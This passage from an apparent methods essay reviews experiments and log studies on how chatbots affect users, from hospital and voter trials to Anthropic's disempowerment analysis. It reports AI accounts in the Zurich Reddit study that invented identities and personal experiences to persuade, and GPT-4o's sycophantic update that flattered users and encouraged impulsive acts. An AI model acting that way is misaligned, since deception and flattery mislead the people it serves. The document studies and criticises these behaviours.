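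The researchers found no significant differences in prescribing, testing or return visits. After the trial ended, the exposed doctors' decisions were also indistinguishable from the unexposed doctors'.

However, exposure was very low. Chatbot users made 998 visits over the month, or between eight and nine per exposed doctor, and were about 8.5% of those doctors' online patients. Their share of all the doctors' patients was even lower, because about a third of the hospital's patients walked in without booking online. Doctors might well change their habits if half of their patients arrived with the same advice. The test is also less precise than one would expect from thousands of visits, because it compares 117 doctors with 62 others, and doctors vary in how much they prescribe.

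An effect could also carry over between visits, because the computer made a new random draw for each booking and the same patient might have the link in the first week and be in the control group in the third. In an analysis of only each patient's first visit during the trial, the link lowered prescribing by 3.7 points and raised testing by 3.6, so the main results don't depend on repeat visits.

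### Later visits and patients' opinions

Chen and colleagues also looked at the same patients' visits from October to December 2025. Patients who had received the link for their first visit in the trial were 1.6 points more likely to get a test at these later visits (interval −0.2 to 3.4). If the estimate is right, about 44% of the first-visit effect on testing persisted, but the data are compatible with none of it persisting. The difference in prescribing was −0.3 points (−1.9 to 1.3), so most or all of that effect had disappeared.

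In the survey after the visit, patients with the link were 3.2 percentage points less likely to say they were very satisfied, 3.5 points less likely to say communication was very smooth, and 4.1 points less likely to say they would fully follow the doctor's advice. Only the last difference is significant at the 5% level (confidence interval −7.8 to −0.4). The hospital's records show no detectable change in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests that doctors ordered.

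Only 11% of patients with the link and 13.5% of those without it answered the survey. Lee bounds, which account for the difference in response rates, put the effect on intended compliance between −15.5 and −3.2 percentage points and the effect on satisfaction between −16.7 and +0.5. These bounds were calculated from the unadjusted percentages and don't allow for sampling error. The evidence that the chatbot made patients less willing to follow advice is suggestive at best, and the evidence on satisfaction is weaker.

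Chen's preregistration also listed visit length and the content of medical notes among the primary outcomes, but the article gives no estimates for either. The preregistration planned a two-week trial, but the trial ran for a month. Extending a trial after looking at early results makes chance findings more likely, though there is no indication that Chen did so. The effect on prescribing is more than seven standard errors from zero, so it would be hard to explain as a chance finding, but the effect on return visits is much less certain.

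### An access trial in which everyone used the chatbot

Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 California voters in October 2024 for their paper *BallotBot*. They randomly assigned half of them a chatbot that answered questions using the state's official voter guide, and gave the rest the same guide as a web page. Participants then took a quiz about a ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties, with the chatbot or guide open beside the questions, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Everyone assigned the chatbot used it at least once, so the intent-to-treat effect (the effect of being assigned the chatbot) was also the effect of using it.

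BallotBot raised the share of correct answers to in-depth questions by 13.7 points, from 75.7%. It made no detectable difference on basic questions, which people could answer from the first page or two of the guide. Participants pasted in quiz questions for about 35% of their messages to BallotBot, so the score partly reflects how well the chatbot could look up answers. A week later, participants took another quiz without either source, and there was no sign that the BallotBot group remembered more than the guide group. It scored 0.3 points lower (interval −3.6 to 3.0).

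Ash and colleagues also conclude that BallotBot made people better judges of their own performance. Average confidence didn't change, but on in-depth questions the rate of confident wrong answers fell by 13.6 points from 24.8%, a drop of 55%. The rate of all wrong answers fell by 56%, from 24.3% to 10.6%. So people who still got a question wrong seem to have been about as sure of themselves as before, and the drop in overconfidence may just reflect the drop in errors. This comparison is rough because the two rates must have different denominators. If they had the same one, confident wrong answers (24.8%) would have outnumbered all wrong answers (24.3%).

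There was no clear effect on voting, but the estimates are imprecise. On rent control, for instance, the BallotBot group was 8.6 percentage points more likely to report voting yes, with an interval from about −5 to 22. In addition, 37.6% of participants had dropped out by the survey after the election.

Participants were free to reopen their source between the two quizzes, and about 13% of the guide group and a similar share of the BallotBot group did. In the BallotBot group, those who reopened it scored 9.2 points higher on the second quiz than those who didn't. They were also older and much less likely to be Republican, and they may have been more interested in the election. Ash and colleagues caution that people chose whether to return, but they see some support for a causal reading because the gap barely changed when they adjusted for measured traits. The researchers sent everyone a reminder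 with a link. If they had sent it to a random half, they could have used it as an instrument for reopening BallotBot.

### When the control group already has a chatbot

Only 23% of the voters in the BallotBot trial had never used AI, and the use of other chatbots has since grown. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to about half, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), although the wording of the question changed. A trial that gives a chatbot to a random half of such a population measures the effect of additional access.

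Sometimes people in the control group use AI during the experiment. In a productivity experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), researchers saved participants' answers every minute and looked for signs of AI, such as emojis, bullet points and sudden jumps in length. They estimated that 13% of the control group had used it, so the groups' rates of use differed by about 70 percentage points. If such an experiment found an intent-to-treat effect of 7 points, the complier effect would be about 10 points (7 divided by 0.7). That estimate would not cover people who use AI whether or not anyone gives it to them.

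Researchers can divide by the difference in use only if they know how many people in the control group use AI. They often don't, because people can open another chatbot at home. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a hospital whose patients were mostly rural and had little experience with digital technology. Even there, the unexposed doctors guessed that 16% of their patients had consulted an AI tool, and the exposed doctors guessed 25%. The 9-point gap is close to the 8.5% who had used the hospital's chatbot. The doctors may have overestimated how many patients used other AI tools, but some patients probably did.

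Suppose a quarter of the people who used the hospital's chatbot would otherwise have asked another one and received the same advice. The link would have had no effect on them, so the 27-point average drop would come from a drop of about 36 points among the other three-quarters, who would otherwise have had no AI advice. If nearly everyone already asked ChatGPT before seeing a doctor, the same trial might find no effect, even if chatbots were influencing every visit.

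### Taking chatbots away

Researchers can study how chatbots affect people who already use them by taking away their access. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI for either 14 days or one day, and blocked access to more than 30 AI assistants. This largely prevents people from switching to another chatbot, though participants might still have used one on another device.

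Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for 14 days than in the control group, which gave it up for one day (interval about −0.19 to −0.01). The 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. But participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable. The control group's one-day break was partly meant to reduce this problem, but giving up AI for two weeks is a much bigger sacrifice than giving it up for a day.

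Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. That figure is less reliable because the groups answered the follow-up survey at different rates, 76% in the 14-day group and 66% in the one-day group.

Removing a chatbot doesn't necessarily have the opposite effect of introducing one. A new user may take months to stop asking colleagues for help, while someone who loses access has to find help that day. The two kinds of trial also cover different people. Trials that offer access measure the effect on people who don't yet use a chatbot but would accept one, while Zhao and colleagues studied regular users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The people who depend on it most may have turned down the money, but an outage cuts them off too.

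## Experiments on live platforms

Most participants in the trials described so far knew they had joined a study, and many were paid. Experiments on live platforms come closer to everyday life because they change what a random share of people encounter on a site or app they already use. Outside researchers have run some of these experiments, with or without permission, and AI companies run others on their own users.

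### AI accounts in a Reddit debate

Users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders can award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, an anonymous team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. The team's draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, covers comments on 1,061 posts.

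A computer randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the language models were given only the post. For personalized replies, they were also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's Reddit history. For the third kind, the team used a version of GPT-4o it had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

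| | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI replies | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI replies | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Comments by ordinary users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Random assignment supports comparisons only among the first three rows. If the groups were about equal in size, personalized replies had a 1.2 percentage point advantage over generic ones, with an interval from about −7 to 10, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether personal details helped.

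The team's headline result, that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, compares AI comments with whatever other users wrote. The human success rate depends heavily on which comments are counted. The Zurich team counted only direct replies to the post. In a larger set of r/ChangeMyView discussions on social and political topics, *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) found deltas for 38,165 of 3,690,687 comments, or about 1%. Among comments that the poster answered, the share was about 7%. Many human comments probably fail because the poster never reads them, and the AI comments usually went up after a delay of only about 15 minutes. The team reports that its results held after adjusting for timing, but that adjustment doesn't account for people choosing which posts to answer and how much effort to make.

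Even a perfect human baseline wouldn't show how much the AI changed posters' minds, because someone who awarded it a delta might otherwise have been persuaded an hour later by a person making the same point. To estimate the effect, the team could have withheld AI comments from a random share of eligible posts and compared how often posters in each group awarded a delta to anyone.

The team also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they later disappeared from the forum. About 70 of the remaining 478 led to a delta for the AI. If none of the dropped posts did, the AI's success rate would fall from about 15% to 7%. This doesn't erase the AI's lead, because a fair comparison would treat human comments on deleted posts the same way. But the posts were deleted after the AI had commented, and a poster who felt beaten or annoyed may have been more likely to delete.

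### Does a delta mean a changed belief?

According to *Winning Arguments* (2016), posters who award a delta have to explain how and why their view changed. They award it for their own reasons, in a real discussion, so it is less vulnerable to demand effects than a rating in a paid survey.

A delta is still a crude measure of belief. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that it is a yes-or-no signal that one person gives by their own standards, and that it almost certainly misses smaller shifts. Suppose posters award a delta only after moving at least 20 points on a 100-point scale. A comment that moves every poster by 10 points would earn no deltas, while one that moves a fifth of posters by 20 points and the rest not at all would earn deltas from 20% of them, even though its average effect is only 4 points. A delta also can't record that a poster became more convinced of their original view.

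A poster might also award a delta for a smaller change of mind when a commenter describes a painful experience, out of respect or sympathy. The AI could then earn more deltas without changing beliefs more. Nobody followed up with the posters, so how long any change lasted is unknown.

The result covers people who had asked strangers to argue with them and who are probably easier to persuade than most. The threads were public, so many others may have seen the comments. Readers can also award deltas, but the team didn't randomly assign any readers to a group that wouldn't see the AI's comments, so it couldn't estimate the effect on them. Some posters may have been bots, and Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticizes the study for lacking controls for bots and trolls.

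### What the AI wrote

After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them by persuasive tactic, and had people check samples of the labels. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or background. In 65% it appealed to personal experience, which it didn't have, and in 75% it appealed to outside sources such as laws or studies.

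The treatment therefore combined AI arguments with invented life stories. A chatbot couldn't use those stories in the same way if people knew it was a chatbot, so the delta rates are a poor guide to what ChatGPT would achieve with the same arguments.

The released comments don't show which tactics worked, because the archive doesn't link them to the three conditions. If each condition produced about a third of the comments, the 43% with an invented identity must have come from more than one condition, so they included some generic replies or some from the specially trained model. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the AI appealed to authority and disagreed far more often than human commenters, but they took the human figures from earlier studies and left a comparison with human comments in the same threads to future work.

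### Secrecy and consent

The Zurich researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". The scientific reason, according to their abstract, is that people in paid online experiments know they are being observed, which may change how they respond. A poster who knows that a comment comes from an AI in a persuasion study may react to the study instead of the comment. Covert influence campaigns also hide their source, so a researcher who wants to measure how well such campaigns work has some reason to do the same.

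The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. Their announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists AI accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In it, they also accuse the team of switching from the "values based arguments" in its approved plan to personalized ones without going back to the ethics commission. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows that an instruction to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding.

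The university at first called the risks minimal and defended publication. Low risk would not answer the objection about consent. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in research are providing a service and must be told about the risks even when these are low. The experiment also harms the forum by giving its members reason to wonder whether they are arguing with a machine, a concern Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University raised in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). This harms research too, since members who suspect bots will respond differently in the next study.

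According to Jaidka and Ahmed's timeline, the experiment ended before the researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, although the paper's abstract describes the backlash as halting it. The moderators told the community on April 26. The backlash led the researchers to decide not to publish. The principal investigator also received a formal warning, and Reddit banned the accounts.

Researchers can get people's consent and still conceal a good deal from them. In their study of AI and elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues had everyone agree to take part but didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants agreed to talk to a chatbot with a hidden aim, and learned about the aim in a full debriefing at the end. In both studies, participants still knew they were in a study. A forum could reduce this awareness by asking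 members to opt in to a trial in which an undisclosed AI might answer their posts at some point over the next six months. Most would have stopped thinking about the trial by the time the AI replied, although the members who opted in might differ from those who declined.

### Chatbots for people who post insults

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a live experiment on Reddit with the permission of moderators and users. They approached the moderators of 58 forums, and seven forums took part. When moderators removed a comment that software had also rated as highly toxic (rude or abusive), the commenter could receive an invitation to chat with a bot about their online behavior. Of the 7,393 people invited between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 agreed to take part, unpaid.

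Foote and colleagues studied forum users whose comments had been removed. They randomly assigned 553 of them to a chatbot and 340 to a control group that heard nothing more. In the first wave, the bots discussed the removed comment, in some cases by telling stories or citing the forum's rules. Many users found this condescending, so the bots in the second wave were more casual and asked about online behavior in general. The researchers tracked both groups' posts for four weeks after the removal.

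The people who chatted behaved about the same afterwards as the control group, although many of the transcripts look encouraging. In the second wave, 34% of conversations contained some self-reflection and only 11% contained hostility. One person promised to "spread less toxicity online".

| Effect of being assigned a chatbot | First wave (396 people) | Second wave (497) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having another comment removed | −2.4 points (−13.2 to 8.4) | +0.2 points (−8.0 to 8.5) |
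| Chance of suspension by Reddit | not measured | −0.8 points (−6.3 to 4.6) |
| Change in average toxicity of comments | −0.09 SD (−0.32 to 0.15) | +0.05 SD (−0.13 to 0.22) |

Researchers who analyze conversation logs without a control group might have concluded from these transcripts that the bots worked. People who express regret for a comment may have been unlikely to write another one even without the bot. Others may express regret because it seems expected, or mean it and then lose their temper again.

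### What the null result rules out

In the second wave, moderators removed another comment from roughly 60% of the control group. When both waves are combined and weighted by their precision, the estimated effect on this rate is −0.8 percentage points, with an interval from about −7 to 6. So the bots almost certainly didn't cut the rate from 60% to 45%, but they could have cut it to 55%. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 9 points.

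The estimates cover only the 12% of invited people who agreed to talk. If the conversation did lower their chance of another removal by 5 percentage points, and the invitation had no effect on anyone else, inviting everybody would lower the overall rate by only 0.6 points. The experiment can't show what the invitation itself does, because the control group got one too. Perhaps a message about a removed comment makes people behave better whether or not a conversation follows.

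The null result also doesn't contradict the experiments in which chatbots changed beliefs, because Foote and colleagues didn't measure beliefs, and some participants already knew that their comments were toxic. The typical conversation had only three messages from each side, and the bots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old. A newer model might do better, or it might produce more thoughtful transcripts without changing behavior.

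Foote and colleagues considered whether the bots improved some people and made others worse, so that the effects canceled out. They found that people who had reflective or hostile conversations changed no differently from the rest, and concluded that canceling was unlikely to be the main explanation. This is weak evidence, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to those kinds of conversation. The two waves' invitations also probably attracted different people, which may partly explain why the second wave's conversations were friendlier. The second invitation was milder, and 9% of people accepted it, compared with 20% in the first wave.

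The study's outcome measures are a strength. Removals depend on moderators' decisions rather than participants' self-reports. Toxicity scores are missing for only 8 of the 893 people, whereas the Zurich experiment lost more than half of its posts.

### An A/B test that looked favorable

Companies that run chatbots can experiment on their existing users without recruiting participants. In an A/B test, a company gives a random group of users a new version of its model while others keep the current one, then compares the two groups.

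OpenAI ran an A/B test before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the other results.

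The launch finished on April 25. Over the weekend, OpenAI monitored how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

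The A/B test may have correctly estimated the update's effects on ratings and use, the outcomes it measured. But users may well rate a chatbot highly because it tells them they are right. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, validation mainly made conversations more enjoyable. Suppose an update raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 70% to 75%, and the share of users who are certain they were right in a family quarrel from 50% to 60%. A company that records only ratings would detect the improvement in ratings but not the increase in certainty, however many users it tested.

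Ratings were an especially poor safeguard here because OpenAI had also used them to train the update. It later said that adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signals had probably increased the flattery. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test based on approval, whatever its effect on users.

Frequency of use is just as ambiguous, because people may return to a chatbot because it solved their problem or because it agrees with them when their friends don't. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that one version of ChatGPT won its A/B tests because users came back more often, while the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic.

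OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its account gives no estimate of how many users changed their minds or acted on bad advice, so the withdrawal isn't evidence of a measured effect on beliefs.

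### What a company could add

A company could keep a random share of users, called a holdout group, on the old version of a chatbot for several months after everyone else gets the new one. This group shows what would have happened without the update. If every user switches at once, the company can only compare users before and after the launch, and an election or a school holiday in between could also affect their beliefs and how they use the chatbot. Keeping the same group off a series of updates would show the updates' combined effect, which may be noticeable even if each update does little.

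A holdout group keeps using the old version of a chatbot, so comparing it with other users measures the effect of the new version, not the effect of having a chatbot at all. Some people will use two accounts and get both versions, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller. If the old version turns out to be dangerous, the company would have to end the holdout early.

To learn about beliefs, the company could survey random samples of both groups some weeks later. Whatever they discussed with the chatbot, everyone should get the same questions, for example about disputed facts or how sure they are of a recent decision. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's original statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company would need answers from only about one in 18,000 of them to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Velez and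 colleagues estimated for stealth persuasion. Getting answers from similar people in both groups would be harder. Users who enjoy being flattered may be more willing to answer the survey, in which case researchers could use Lee bounds, as they do for other kinds of dropout.

Detecting rare harms requires much larger groups. Suppose an update doubled the share of users who take some dangerous step in a given week, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Among 500 million users, an additional 50,000 people would take that step each week. A test would need about 235,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and someone would have to record who took the step.

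Some outcomes are best reported by other people, since a user who has wrongly become sure of being right will not report that as a problem. A company could invite pairs of friends or partners to join a study, randomly assign one person in each pair to a version of the chatbot, and ask the other a month later whether the two had quarreled and whether either had apologized. The person answering shouldn't know which version the other used. Both would have to consent, and pairs who agree may get along better than most, but random assignment would still make the two groups comparable.

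After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, and to improve its A/B tests. It also planned to let some users opt in to early versions. Sycophancy tests measure the model's answers, not their effect on users. The volunteers could reveal problems the company hadn't thought of, but their feedback wouldn't measure the new version's causal effect unless OpenAI randomly assigned some of them to keep the old one.

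## What conversation logs can and cannot show

AI companies hold records of millions of conversations. Researchers can study these logs without recruiting anyone or changing anyone's chatbot, and they can find problems too rare to show up in most experiments. Something that happens in 1 conversation in 10,000 would probably not appear in a trial with 1,000 conversations, but it would appear about 100 times in a million. But a log contains only what the user typed and what the chatbot replied.

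### How researchers turn conversations into percentages

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

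Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland (reality distortion). It might pressure them into ranking jobs above nature when that doesn't reflect what they really value (value judgment distortion). Or they might submit a public comment, drafted by the chatbot, that misstates their position (action distortion).

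To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations for them, in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. It kept 110,233, or about 7%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, leaving a small error uncorrected counts as mild, and confirming a delusion counts as severe.
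3. The same model wrote a short description of what the user and the chatbot did.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group for the researchers to read.

The table gives the resulting rates. The moderate rates come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
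| Reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Each severe rate is below one in a thousand overall, but rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%). The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that behaved exactly like Claude but had fewer programmers among its users would therefore have a higher overall rate.

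### A risky conversation is not a measured effect

Sharma and colleagues explain "potential" by comparing a chatbot to a doctor. Doctors control prescriptions and know more than their patients, so they could easily mislead patients, whether or not they do. Similarly, if a user asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative and gets a confident yes, the conversation has potential for distortion even if the user ignores the answer.

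The last column of the table covers what the researchers call actualized disempowerment, where the conversation contains some sign that the distortion occurred. For example, a user might act on a false belief that Claude confirmed, or come back and say they regret sending a message Claude wrote. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates lower bounds, because many people who regret a message will never tell the chatbot.

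Even these signs don't establish a causal effect. Suppose the woman who quarreled with her brother tells Claude that he is manipulative. Claude agrees, and she replies that everything makes sense now. She may have been just as sure before she started typing, since she raised the idea. She may also change her mind by morning. The log ends before she next speaks to her brother, so it can't show whether she treats him differently. Nobody knows Y(0), what she would have believed without the conversation. In an experiment, researchers can at least measure Y(1), her belief after the conversation, but they usually can't get even that from a log.

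Claude also heard only her side. Potential reality distortion most often concerned what other people think or feel, which neither Claude nor the model rating the conversation can check. Her brother may really be manipulative. In such cases, the label means that the chatbot was more confident than it had reason to be, but the user's belief may still be true.

Signs of actualized disempowerment were more common when users seemed vulnerable, for instance after a bereavement or a breakup. Vulnerable people may be easier to influence, but people going through a breakup also send more messages they regret, with or without a chatbot, so comparing different kinds of users doesn't show whether the chatbot made a difference.

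Logs are much better evidence of what the chatbot does than of how it changes users' beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found that potential reality distortion usually came from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already believed, and seldom from Claude making up facts. Anthropic can try to correct that behavior without knowing how many people it has misled.

### When most of the flags are wrong

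Automated labels contain mistakes, and even a low error rate can ruin an estimate of something rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is a real case. A classifier (a model that assigns labels) catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. In a million conversations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
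| Other conversations | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. Someone who counted every flag as correct would report a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

Researchers can correct the count if they know how often the classifier errs. Let p be the true rate, s the share of real cases it catches, and f the share of other conversations it wrongly flags. Then

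share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, which is the correct rate. But the result depends heavily on f. If a researcher used 0.9% for f instead of 1%, the result would be about 2 in 1,000, twice the true rate, and using 1.1% would give a negative number.

A more reliable method is to have people check a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 1,000 and found 83 real cases, researchers could estimate that about 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations are real cases, with a margin of error of roughly 200. Estimating how many cases the classifier missed is harder. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably contain none, and even if it did contain none, the full set could still include nearly 3,000 missed cases.

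### How well did the labels hold up?

To validate their labels, Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient test, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would meet it for every rating except "severe".

The team deliberately included many conversations that seemed severe. This was a sensible way to test whether the model recognizes severe cases, but it provides little information about false alarms in ordinary conversations. Even if the model had raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary conversations, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

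Even a much lower error rate would matter here. The model gave a severe rating for reality distortion to about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations that passed the first filter. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations it read, nearly all of the 1,140 would be false alarms. There is no evidence that the error rate was that high, but 50 conversations are too few to rule it out. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

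False positives could also inflate the count of conversations with signs of actualized reality distortion. The classifier flagged about 720, or one in ten of the roughly 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If it wrongly flagged 5% of those 7,200, about half of the 720 would be mistakes, and the supposed lower bound could be too high. The researchers checked the classifier against only a handful of confirmed examples. They argue that if it were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many obvious ones during their search.

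Missed cases, by contrast, lower the estimates. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first filter discarded 11.7% of those that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. If it missed the same share of severe reality distortion cases, the corrected rate would be 0.086% instead of 0.076%.

The differences between topics are more trustworthy than the rates. A constant false-alarm rate adds about the same amount to every topic's rate, so it couldn't produce a gap between 8% and less than 1%. The measured gap could still be too large if the model tends to misclassify ordinary sympathy as excessive agreement, since sympathy is more common in conversations about relationships than about code.

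Privacy rules make all these checks harder. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups use the same kind of tool to ask their own questions about some 250,000 conversations. Claude answered each question for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. Nobody could read the conversations to check whether a badly worded question had put them in the wrong category. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Sharma and colleagues' validation has a similar weakness. It used 50 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, and these may differ from the rest.

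### Approval ratings and the rise over time

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than unrated ones, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 rated conversations to study changes between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion.

This doesn't prove that people prefer such replies. Users who come for reassurance may be easier to please than users who come with broken code, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more balanced answer. An A/B test like OpenAI's could measure that.

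When there were signs that distortion had actually happened, ratings were below average for distorted value judgments and actions but above average for distorted beliefs about reality. The low ratings for actions are unsurprising because the classifier counts expressions of regret as a sign of distortion. The result for value judgments is doubtful because the researchers never found a confirmed example to test that classifier on. The high ratings for reality distortion make sense if people who have adopted a false belief don't know that it is false.

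The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to these or any other models, because it took place over several months, and a change caused only by a new model should appear more suddenly. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, for example, or different people may have started using Claude.

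Only a minority of users rate conversations, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 30 with potential for distortion and 500 rated to complain about wrong answers. If a better model halves the number of complaints, only 750 rated conversations remain. The share with potential for distortion rises from 3% to 4%, even though those 30 conversations are the same.

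The researchers tested whether a shift in topics explained the increase. Personal topics became more common over the year, which would raise the overall rate by itself, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift can't explain the whole increase. A drop in complaints could still explain all of it, because people also complain about wrong answers to questions about health or relationships.

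### Linking conversations to people

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the severe cases came from many people or a few. If every conversation had the same 1 in 1,300 chance of severe potential for reality distortion, someone with 500 conversations a year would have a 32% chance of at least one. If nearly all the cases came from a small group, most users would never have one, while a few would have them every week. The second situation may be more worrying, because a false belief could be building up over many conversations. Single transcripts also leave out what came before. A decision that seems sudden may follow months of discussion with the chatbot or a therapist.

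In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and MIT used a model to label more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional use, such as loneliness or seeking support. They linked conversations to users and found that, among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed any particular sign rarely or never, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. This group would barely affect an average over all users.

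The researchers also showed users a short pop-up survey and received 4,076 responses. For about 400 people, they could compare the answers with the labels. Those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of emotional use. This agreement between the labels and people's own answers is useful evidence that the labels measure something real, but it doesn't show that the conversations caused the feeling of friendship. People who already saw ChatGPT as a friend may have talked to it differently. The survey asked them only once, and answering was voluntary.

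Phang and colleagues followed the heavy users for weeks. Some showed more emotional signs over that time and others showed fewer, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives were responsible.

Their study also shows why logs alone can mislead about causes. In a separate set of about 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice chats as in text chats. But when the team randomly assigned voice or text in the four-week trial with 981 participants, they found no clear evidence that voice made people more emotional. They suggest that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. The trial is an imperfect check, because many participants had assigned topics and fewer than half of the 2,539 people recruited finished, but it makes it much less plausible that voice itself caused the difference in the logs.

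### Adjusting for what researchers can see

Researchers who can't assign anything at random often try to compare cases that are otherwise similar. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above some Google results. It used data from 900 American adults who let software record their browsing in March 2025. The click rate was 8% with a summary and 15% without one, matching the figures that Aral and colleagues cite. People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

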